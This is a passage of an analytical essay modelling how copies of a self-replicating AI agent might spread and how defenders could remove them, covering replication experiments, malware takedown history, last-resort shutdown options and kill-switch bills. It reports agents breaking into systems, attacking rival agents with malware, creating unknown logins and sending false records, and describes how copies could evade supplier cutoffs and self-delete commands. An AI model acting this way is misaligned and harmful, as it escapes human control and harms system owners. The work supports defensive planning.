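A copy that consists of only the harness and memory needs no GPU, so it can run on a small, cheap server, but it has to pay for everything the model reads and writes. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, after the 20% price cut reported in Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks. A copy that worked at this rate around the clock would spend about $850 a day, more than 20 times as much as the copy on an A100.

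Few copies would work that way. Unlike a rented GPU, a rented model costs nothing while the agent is waiting, and writing a 200-word email costs about a cent even with Fable 5.2. The agent could also use a cheaper model for simple work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an operating cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5.

These copies' greatest advantage is their low setup cost. If a new one cost $20 to set up instead of $240, and earned the same $24 a day after expenses, the formula would give a growth rate of 120% a day. Money would then hardly limit the population, which would instead be limited by how quickly the copies could open new accounts with companies that sell access to models.

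When a supplier closes a copy's account, the copy needs another supplier, and switching is technically easy. Scott Shambaugh's anonymous attacker was already switching between models from several companies. OpenRouter offers many companies' models through a single interface and accepts cryptocurrency. But a copy that has lost its only model can't work out what to do next, so it stops unless its harness has a replacement arranged in advance.

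An intermediary such as OpenRouter may also make the copies easier to stop. If they all use it, their requests pass through one company, which can look for similarities between the requests and close the accounts together. Copies that spread their requests over many suppliers would avoid this, but only if they could keep opening accounts. Payment systems like Lightning may eventually let customers pay for each request without an account. A supplier would then have no accounts to close and would have to recognise the copies by what they ask the model to do.

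Losing access to the best models would still hurt the copies financially, even if they found substitutes. The rough calculation for freelance work suggests that an agent using Fable 5.2 makes a profit, while one using a model at the level of GPT-5.5 loses money. A few leading companies could therefore make many copies unprofitable by cutting off access, without finding the machines the copies run on. This would work less well against agents that make their money from crime, which may need only a mediocre model.

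A copy with savings could also rent a GPU and run an open-weight model itself. With $1,000, it could rent an A100 at $1.50 an hour for almost four weeks while it looked for a new source of income. No model supplier could then cut it off, but the company renting out the GPU still could.

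## Whether copies would multiply faster than they are removed

Whether an agent's copies run on hijacked computers or rented ones, defenders remove some of them while the others make more. The simplest model of this contest needs three quantities: N, the number of running copies; b, the number of new copies each copy makes per day; and d, the removal rate. The population then changes at the rate

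dN/dt = (b − d)N

For example, if 1,000 copies each make 0.2 new copies a day and defenders remove 5% of copies a day, the population grows by 150 copies on the first day. As long as both rates stay the same, it keeps growing by 15% a day. It shrinks only if defenders remove copies faster than new ones are made.

### A worked example

Both rates are easier to picture as times. A population growing at rate b doubles in 0.693 ÷ b days, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If defenders remove copies at rate d, the median survival of a copy is 0.693 ÷ d days, meaning that half of the copies last at least that long.

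Suppose a population would double every 3 days if nobody interfered, so the copying rate is b = 0.693 ÷ 3 = 0.231 per day. If the median survival is 10 days, the removal rate is d = 0.693 ÷ 10 = 0.069 per day. The net growth rate is then 0.162 per day, so the population still doubles every 4.3 days. To make it shrink, defenders would have to get the median survival below 3 days, the doubling time without removal.

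The table shows other combinations.

| Doubling time without removal | Median survival of 3 days | Median survival of 10 days | Median survival of 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Doubles every 1.5 days | Doubles every 1.1 days | Doubles every 1.1 days |
| 3 days | Stays constant | Doubles every 4.3 days | Doubles every 3.8 days |
| 7 days | Halves every 5.3 days | Doubles every 23 days | Doubles every 14 days |
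| 14 days | Halves every 3.8 days | Halves every 35 days | Stays constant |

Removal barely affects a population that doubles every day, but it can stop one that doubles every two weeks. Copies that must save money to pay for new copies, like those in the illustrative budget that doubled every 7 days, are therefore much more vulnerable to removal than copies that spread quickly by breaking into computers.

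Even a shrinking population takes a long time to disappear. If the number of copies falls at a net rate of 10% a day, going from a million to one takes about 138 days, and half of that time is spent going from 1,000 to one. If the copies would double every 3 days when left alone, defenders would have to remove half of them within about 2.1 days of their creation, and keep doing so for four and a half months.

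If defenders relaxed and the median survival time went back to 10 days, a single surviving copy would have about a 70% chance of founding a new population before anyone removed it. That population could reach a million again in roughly three months.

Delay lengthens the cleanup for the same reason. A population of copies that doubles every 3 days grows tenfold in 10 days. If defenders then shrink it at a net rate of 10% a day, they need 23 days to undo that growth.

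### The supply of machines

No population can keep doubling, because the agent eventually runs out of machines. Let K be the number of machines it could use. As copies fill them up, more of their attempts are wasted on machines that already have a copy, which slows the growth:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

The population stops growing when N = K(1 − d/b), which is 70% of the usable machines at the rates from the worked example. If 100,000 machines were usable, the agent would settle at about 70,000 copies. Defenders would remove about 4,900 copies a day, and the agent would replace them.

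This assumes that the agent can return to a machine after defenders have cleaned it. If owners also repair every machine they clean so that the agent can't get back in, the standard epidemic model predicts that, at the same rates, the population would peak at about 34% of the usable machines and then die out for lack of targets. About 96% of the machines would have had a copy at some point, but defenders would not have had to remove copies any faster.

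The supply of suitable GPUs limits how many copies can run their own model. Few internet-facing servers have these GPUs, though Air and colleagues expect the supply to grow as companies install more. Copies that rent a model instead are limited by the number of accounts they can open and pay for.

### Why copying time is not doubling time

Each copy in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues warn that this is faster than people can respond by hand.

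The population could not keep doubling every hour for a full day, because the agent would run out of GPUs. At that rate, one copy would become a million in 20 hours, and after 33 hours there would be more copies than people on Earth. The agent would also be unlikely to start that fast, because Palisade started timing after its agent already had the address of a vulnerable machine with the right hardware.

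In a rough example, how fast an agent multiplies depends mostly on how long it takes to find machines it can copy itself to. Suppose the agent spends five minutes examining each machine, one machine in 1,000 has both a suitable GPU and a flaw the agent can exploit, and a third of its attempts on such machines succeed, as they did for Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests. It then has to examine about 3,000 machines for each new copy, which takes more than ten days. Breaking in and copying take only about three hours, including two failed attempts. The population doubles about every 7 days, and making the copying instantaneous would shorten that by only two hours.

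If only one machine in 3,000 were suitable, the doubling time would be about 22 days. A median survival of 14 days would then be short enough for the population to shrink. The search figures are invented, and nobody has published a measurement of how quickly an agent finds usable GPU machines on the open internet. Without one, b could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The Toronto worm is a better guide than Palisade's chain to how fast copies would multiply, because it had to find its own targets. It took about five days to spread from one machine to half of the 33 in its network, doubling every 1.2 days on average. Each doubling took more than 30 times as long as Palisade's agent took per copy, even though every machine in the worm's network had a planted flaw and nobody was defending the network.

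Ordinary worms can spread much faster when many machines share a flaw. Guan and colleagues recall that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. An agent that found such a flaw wouldn't need a new plan for each target, so its doubling time could suddenly fall from days to hours. The ceiling would still apply, since most of those machines couldn't run the model.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

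The latest industry figure is slightly worse for defenders than the ten days that Palisade cited. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reports that the median time to detect an intruder rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. If the median copy survived for 14 days, d would be about 0.05, and a population that doubled every 3 days when left alone would double every 3.8 days.

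The 14 days are only a rough guide to how long copies would survive. Copies could last longer, because an intruder may remain after it is detected and the statistics leave out intrusions that nobody noticed. But they could also be removed sooner. The figure describes an intrusion into a whole organisation, and investigators who find one copy will probably look for others on the same network and remove them together. An agent that runs a large model and keeps attacking other machines would also find it harder to stay hidden for weeks than a human spy, who can sit quietly on a network.

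Individual cases also differ widely from the median. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise partly to intruders who hid on edge devices, such as the routers that connect a company's network to the internet. These devices usually lack standard monitoring. In espionage cases the time can reach four months, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of the findings by the security company Positive Technologies.

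These long survivors could keep a population growing even if defenders removed most copies quickly. Suppose 80% of new copies land on closely watched machines, where the median survival is one day, and 20% on neglected machines, where it is 60 days. A population that doubles every 3 days without removal would still double about every two weeks, because the copies on neglected machines would keep making more. The rule from the worked example would wrongly predict that this population shrinks, because half of all new copies would be gone within 1.4 days.

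So the 3-day threshold is reliable only if all copies face about the same risk of removal. Defenders who already clean up watched machines within a day would gain little by doing it in an hour, and should look for neglected machines instead. But copies on edge devices would usually have to rely on a model running on a GPU machine, which might be easier to find than the devices themselves.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

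The model treats b and d as separate, but an agent that spreads faster also attracts more attention, partly because it has to move large files. An agent might therefore do better by spreading more slowly. If a conspicuous population would double every day without removals, but its copies have a median survival of 12 hours, it halves every day. If a quieter population would double every week without removals, and its copies have a median survival of 60 days, it doubles about every 8 days.

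Another assumption is that defenders remove copies one at a time. If all copies get in through the same flaw, a single patch can protect thousands of machines, which lowers both b and K. A worm like the Toronto one, which devises a new attack for each target, can switch to another flaw, but it will have fewer machines within reach and will usually spread more slowly because it has lost its easiest way in.

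Fast patching also can't prevent attacks that happen before a patch exists. Positive Technologies reports that attackers now exploit flaws on average seven days before a patch is available. That average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that criminals can already exploit most flaws.

Other malicious programs may compete for the same machines. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, had to convert the same system from Python into different programming languages. When they noticed the conflicting changes, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to attack their rivals. They also shut down the rivals' processes and disabled user accounts.

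If separate populations fought like this on the internet, each would have a higher removal rate and fewer machines. That would help defenders less than it seems, because a machine that one agent takes from another is still hijacked, and its owner may also lose access to accounts. Competition would also favour whichever agent is best at holding on to machines.

Defenders can also use AI, which could raise d a great deal. If it cut the median survival of a copy from 14 days to 2, a population that doubles every 3 days when no copies are removed would instead halve every 6 days. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them, which would lower K. They also propose better detection and more use of divided networks.

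The organisations that need these defences most may get them last. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports that Google could strengthen its systems against such attacks, while patching and building defences can take years at smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems. AI could therefore make well-defended machines safer while leaving the neglected machines that sustain the population of copies.

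### Amodei's six to twelve months

The best-known forecast of rapid spread comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

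He was describing what a swarm could be capable of between about March and September 2027. He started from the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and supposed that a future swarm had greater abilities but was as badly aligned as those agents, meaning that it pursued aims its developers didn't intend. He used the danger to argue for slowing down AI development, so the forecast also assumes that nobody fixes the problem in time. News reports often left out these conditions and shortened the forecast to a prediction that agents will take over the internet.

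Amodei gave no figures for how fast the swarm would spread, how fast defenders would remove it or how many machines it could use. In the growth model, a population that doubled every two weeks after removals would go from one copy to about 67 million in a year, so even fairly slow growth could produce a huge population in that time. This is unlikely because the copying and removal rates, b and d, would have to stay the same throughout. Long before an agent had millions of copies, it would be the most urgent problem in computer security, and the easiest targets would be gone.

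### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism concerns how far an agent could spread. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Her objection is convincing against a literal takeover but less so against an agent that controls 1% of the internet's machines, which would still be an enormous botnet.

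John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the scenario is "completely unrealistic" because today's smart models need massive data centres and very little hardware can host them. This is a good argument about the strongest models. But he also said the fears would seem more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate on other systems, and Palisade had published such evidence four months earlier. Palisade's agents ran on one or two GPUs. A population of such agents would be less capable than the swarm Amodei has in mind, but it could run on far more machines.

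Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that traditional botnets cost little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs either a commercial model, whose provider can cut it off, or an open model and the money for computing power. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The Toronto worm is designed to avoid paying for computing power by using stolen GPUs, but it still can't grow without finding more of them.

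The critics who blame lax security mostly dispute b. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what they were trained to do and that their test environments had "extremely lax" security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributes the Hugging Face break-in to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI going rogue. Sabin adds that for the test, OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous behaviour.

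If they are right, we can learn little from the incident about how quickly agents would spread through well-defended networks. But many real networks are also poorly defended, and an agent can target the weakest. Amodei also notes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so better security at OpenAI alone wouldn't be enough.

A month later, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized the household-device study by Zhou and Freeman, which expanded on Amodei's warning. He found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions doesn't amount to a security crisis.

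Martin is right that the television boxes were far too slow to show fast growth. Anthropic may also benefit from making AI sound powerful, but Palisade and the University of Toronto have no AI model to sell, so that motive can't explain their results.

Fewer of the arguments concern the removal rate, although it matters just as much. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, told Ortutay that there would be "no one to turn you off" if an agent ran on outside hardware, because whoever was paying for the hardware might not know the agent was there. This argument doesn't cover copies that defenders are looking for. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more cautious, telling Reuters, in the story carried by Geo News, that a system spread over many devices without a central service might be difficult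 to contain.

None of them gave a number for d, and neither did Amodei. Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called a malicious swarm "far-fetched", complained to Sabin that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to confident claims that defenders would win. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters that the likelihood is unknown but not zero, and that the outcome is not guaranteed.

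Other experts think that a swarm wouldn't need many machines to be dangerous. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today, and would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, according to Guan and colleagues. In 2024, a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world without any attacker.

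## How governments and companies could try to remove the copies

Defenders can remove copies faster by taking away something the copies need. Police and security companies have done this to malicious software for more than twenty years, and most of their methods would work against at least some copies of an AI agent. Which methods work depends on where the copies get their machines, model and money.

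### What each ordinary measure takes away

| Measure | What the copies lose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, or fixing a software flaw | A way into new machines | The agent is already inside, or can use another flaw |
| Isolating a network | New targets, and contact with a rented or shared model | A copy runs its own model, or somebody reconnects the network too early |
| Revoking credentials | Accounts, rented models and rented machines | The copies have logins that nobody knows about |
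| Seizing servers | Machines that direct the other copies or run their model | No such machine exists, or it is in a country that won't cooperate |
| Remote clean-up under a court order | The running copy itself | Defenders can't reach the machine, or the court has no authority over it |
| Freezing payments | Money for rent | The copies use stolen machines, or a currency that nobody can freeze |
| Withdrawing model files | A public source of fresh weights | The copies carry the weights with them |

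Several of these measures only work together. Patching a machine doesn't remove a copy that is already on it, and deleting the copy without patching the machine lets it come back. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States without asking the owners. The FBI didn't fix the flaws that had let the hackers in or look for anything else they had left behind, so the owners still had to do both.

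Remote clean-up is easiest when the malware has a weakness that defenders can use. PlugX, a spying program, had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and the security company Sekoia worked out how to send the command, and by January 2025 the FBI had used it to clean more than 4,000 US computers. Someone who builds a spreading agent might include a similar command to stay in control. But the Toronto worm could rewrite its own code, so a similar agent could delete the command to avoid being shut down.

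Defenders can revoke credentials quickly, but only if they know which ones exist. In tests, agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on emergency shutdowns.

Withdrawing a model's files from public sites could make the copies easier to find, even after thousands of people have downloaded the files. Some of Palisade's agents fetched their weights from Hugging Face, which looks like normal traffic on a machine used for AI work. Without a public source, each copy would have to send tens of gigabytes to the next machine itself, and a network operator is more likely to notice that. However, withdrawal wouldn't stop any copy that is already running, and other sites may still offer the model. Everyone who uses the model lawfully would also lose access.

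### What past takedowns achieved

In each of five large malware outbreaks, defenders greatly reduced the harm or at least interrupted it, but they never removed the malware permanently.

| Malware | Infected machines | Who acted | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 in about 150 countries | One researcher, then many companies | A variant stopped chip factories in 2018 |
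| Conficker (from 2008) | Several million, by some estimates up to 15 million | Microsoft, security companies and the bodies that run internet addresses | Nearly a million machines still had it in 2015 |
| GameOver Zeus (from 2011) | 500,000 to 1 million | The FBI, Europol, police from more than ten countries, companies and universities | A new version appeared within six weeks |
| Emotet (from 2014) | More than 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Police and prosecutors from eight countries | It returned after less than ten months |
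| BADBOX 2.0 (2025) | More than 1 million by March, more than 10 million by July | Google, the FBI and several security organisations | It was itself the successor to a botnet that Germany had disrupted in 2024 |

Defenders stopped WannaCry largely by luck. Before encrypting a machine's files, the worm tried to contact a web address, and it shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it for about $11 on the first day of the outbreak, without knowing what effect this would have. This stopped most new damage within hours, except on machines that couldn't reach the address. But the worm hadn't disappeared, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

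Containing the Conficker worm took far more organising. Infected machines generated a new list of web addresses each day and checked them for instructions, so defenders had to register or block the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The first version used 250 addresses a day. Microsoft and its partners announced a joint effort in February 2009, about three months after the worm appeared. The creators soon released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread across more than a hundred domain endings, including national ones. The group then persuaded registries around the world to block those as well. The creators never made much use of the botnet and eventually abandoned it.

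GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to steal more than $100 million from bank accounts, is a closer match for a spreading agent because it had no central server. Infected computers passed orders and lists of other infected computers to one another. In 2014, after earlier attempts by researchers had failed, the FBI and its partners fed the computers false lists that made them connect to machines the authorities controlled. They also obtained court orders to block the backup channel. The criminals lost the botnet, but within six weeks someone was spreading a new version that used a different method of communication. Police never caught Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian whom US prosecutors accused of running the original.

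In January 2021, police took over several hundred servers that controlled Emotet, a program that let other criminals into the computers it infected. They then used Emotet's update system to send those computers a file that uninstalled the program that April. Police also arrested two suspected operators in Ukraine, but by November another criminal botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled.

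The BADBOX 2.0 botnet infected the kind of hardware that Zhou and Freeman had in mind, mostly unbranded Android television boxes. Many were sold with the malware already installed, and others picked it up from apps during setup. In December 2024, German authorities cut about 30,000 devices off from the servers of an earlier version. Three months later, the security company HUMAN reported more than a million devices in the new botnet, and in July 2025 Google, which was suing the unnamed operators, put the number above 10 million. Owners can't expect the manufacturer to fix the problem with an update, and the FBI advised them to consider disconnecting suspicious devices from the internet.

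### Where an AI agent would differ from a botnet

In most of these cases, defenders disconnected the infected machines from the botnet's operators and left removing the malware for later. That works because an ordinary botnet does little without orders. Conficker, for example, stayed on a million machines for years and did almost nothing. But a copy of an agent that runs its own model would keep planning after defenders had cut it off from the other copies, so they would have to delete it.

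Cleaning infected computers has been the slow part. The US Justice Department reported in July 2014 that the number of computers infected with GameOver Zeus had fallen by 31% since the operation began, or about 1% a day. If Conficker peaked at 10 million machines, its fall to 1 million over six years averaged about 0.1% a day. If an AI agent's copies would otherwise double every 3 days, defenders would have to remove about 23% of them a day just to keep the number level.

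These two rates probably understate what defenders could do in an emergency. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, who studied the Conficker clean-up in 2015, suggested that some internet providers hadn't bothered because the botnet was already harmless. But they also found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and that infections declined more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines.

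Copies that rent a model, or use one running on a captured GPU machine, are much more like an ordinary botnet, because they stop when they lose their connection to the model. Defenders facing something like the Toronto worm could therefore start with the GPU machines, whose owners are usually companies with technical staff, and clean the weaker machines later.

An agent would also adapt faster than Conficker did. Conficker's creators had to write and release each new version themselves, whereas copies of an agent could start working on a new way to communicate as soon as the old one failed. But copies that had already lost contact couldn't receive details of the new channel, a problem Conficker's creators also faced. If each copy invented its own channel, the population would split into groups that no longer shared money, notes or access to a model.

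Arrests would be less effective against an agent than against a criminal group, at least if the agent had no human partners. Police sometimes stop a criminal group by catching the few people who know how to rebuild its system, but every full copy of an agent has what it needs to rebuild the population of copies.

Unlike older malware, agents act on what they read, and defenders could exploit this weakness. They could use the method from Zhang and colleagues' attack to place an instruction to stop in files and web pages that the copies are likely to read. This would take little effort, but copies that ignored the instruction would survive, and any copies they made might ignore it too.

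The copies would still need the same poorly maintained machines that botnets use, and defenders would still need help from hosting companies, registries and device owners.

### Last resorts: a nuclear pulse

Measures like these depend on defenders having time to work through many machines. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do without that time. He assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He looks only at measures that could work globally and that the country could take alone at short notice. This leaves out most of what a government would try first, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

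The most violent of the three options is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The standard estimate of the pulse's peak field strength is 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, possibly enough to destroy the small electronic parts connected to it.

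Buildings greatly weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, which would bring the 500 volts down to 50. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded because of how companies build them. He also thinks it is practically impossible to know the overall effect on electronics without setting off a real pulse.

The reach is also limited. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and by the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take 1,500. The explosions would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

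The pulse would do enormous harm to people. A slower part of it can wreck power lines and transformers, and it would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. It might harm people more than the copies, because a data centre has thick walls and its own generators, while the homes and hospitals around it depend on the grid. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that where defenders can identify specific targets, cutting their power would probably be better.

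### Last resorts: shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would prevent copies from reaching new machines or coordinating with each other. Vermeer discusses three ways to do it, none of which has a single point of control.

The first uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems at other networks might also treat the change as a fault and automatically reverse it.

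Another target is the domain name system, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The system relies on 13 root servers, which are run by 12 organisations and have nearly 2,000 duplicates around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have a better chance of getting them all to cooperate. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day because other servers store copies of the answers. After that, people would find the internet almost unusable, but an agent might avoid the problem by keeping its own list of numerical addresses.

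Finally, governments could physically disconnect the internet exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables that reportedly carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, and Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic, though large companies' private links and satellites would remain.

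Shutting down the internet would cut connections that hospitals, banks, power stations and emergency services rely on, and the harm would grow each day. The shutdown would only contain the agent, so people would still have to clean every machine, and they would have to organise that work without the internet. Any copy they missed could start spreading again when they reconnected it.

An internet shutdown would affect some copies more than others. Copies that call a rented model would stop almost immediately, as would those on weak machines that use a model running elsewhere. A full copy on its own GPU would keep running but couldn't spread beyond its local network. Vermeer's main doubt about a shutdown is that a very capable AI could set up new routes through systems it controls. Agents as capable as those in Palisade's tests seem unlikely to manage this, so a shutdown would probably contain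 them fairly well. But no government would accept the damage from a shutdown to stop agents that weak, unless they were attacking something vital.

Vermeer isn't fatalistic about stronger systems either. In a later essay, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation and physics.

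### Last resorts: sending AI against AI

The third option is to release software that spreads to the same machines as the rogue agent. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves as widely as possible and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the agent. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the agent's copies and delete them.

Both would need to break into computers and establish themselves there. Vermeer assumes this would be feasible, since the rogue AI would already have done it. He is less sure that they could outcompete the rogue AI. A hunter might need as much independence as its target, and its makers could then lose control of it too. But the hunter could have the advantage of using whole data centres, while the agent would have only the computing power it could steal.

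Vermeer judges these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, suggests what collateral damage they might cause. It deleted another worm called Blaster and then downloaded Microsoft's fix for the flaw both worms used, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Digital vermin would be worse, because they would deliberately slow down every machine, including those the agent had never reached.

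A hunter that entered only machines whose owners had agreed would be far safer. It would resemble ordinary antivirus software with a language model attached. But it would miss machines whose owners didn't respond, and there were many of those in the Conficker case.

### Who would have to agree

Most of these measures need several parties to act within hours or days. In 2025, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran the same two-hour exercise four times for RAND to find out how the US government might cope (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). Each time, 11 to 14 people, including current and former senior officials, played the president's top national security advisers.

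In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players struggled most to decide what to do before they knew who was responsible. They wanted to treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan, but if an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, and a population of copies that doubles every 3 days would grow about fivefold in the week the scenario allowed for finding out who was responsible.

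Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. But the players didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down selectively. They noted that the government would need help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them foreign. In two of the exercises, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

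The exercise is some evidence of what officials would lack, because in all four runs people with relevant experience asked for plans and tools that they didn't believe the government had. It can't show whether a particular measure would work, since the researchers wrote the scenario and made the agents very widespread from the start. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

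One missing plan is how to decide when an incident has become an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear threshold for this, no consistent approach among AI companies, and no shared view between governments and companies of which warning signs matter. Without a threshold, the people in charge have to argue about whether to act while the copies are spreading.

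### Kill switches in late 2026

Interest in an emergency off switch for AI rose sharply after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action its developer didn't intend. In late November Lieu, by then chair of the House Democratic caucus, still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress began, according to Broadband Breakfast's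 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

California moved more cautiously, with a September executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom that asks experts to consider a shutoff, along with independent audits, but doesn't yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Newsom named the experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

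The British government rejected the idea that month. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is right about a model that anyone can download, but it is a weaker reason for having no shutdown power at all, since Britain would still want to clear copies out of its own data centres.

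The American bill has a similar gap. A developer can switch off the model it runs on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's. The Brown paper by Colgan and colleagues sets out six steps of increasing severity, and this is where the third one fails:

1. Monitoring detects that something is wrong.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the agent and revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
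4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities force network companies to cut the facility off.
6. The authorities cut its electricity.

Colgan and colleagues consider an agent that a mid-sized company has built on a licensed model and runs in rented data centre space. The model's developer has no control over the agent, which breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new logins and sends false records to the company running it. Everyone could in principle find the hardware, but they conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even a successful order might not help at first, because data centres in two recent incidents ran on backup power after losing the grid. They accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against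 an agent that can move elsewhere before the order arrives.

They also complain that current proposals mostly cover who should decide, with little on how to carry out the decision. Even who should decide is unsettled. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and what would justify it. If any risky action the developer didn't intend were enough to justify a shutdown, many ordinary software failures could qualify.

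Shutdown technology is further along inside companies, but it depends on detecting the problem. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe cases to become fully automatic. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An automatic shutdown that relied on such monitoring would often fail to trigger.

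The most ambitious proposal would build the switch into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Unlike the other switches, this one could stop a copy running an open-weight model on a stolen GPU. But the GPU's owner would normally keep the licence valid, so the authorities would first have to find out which chips the agent was using. Existing versions would also have to be made harder to tamper with, and the millions of GPUs already in use would still run without a licence.

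Any of these switches can also hurt people who depend on the AI system. McEachran (2026) says in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations need a plan for working without the system.

### Preparations that would lower the cost

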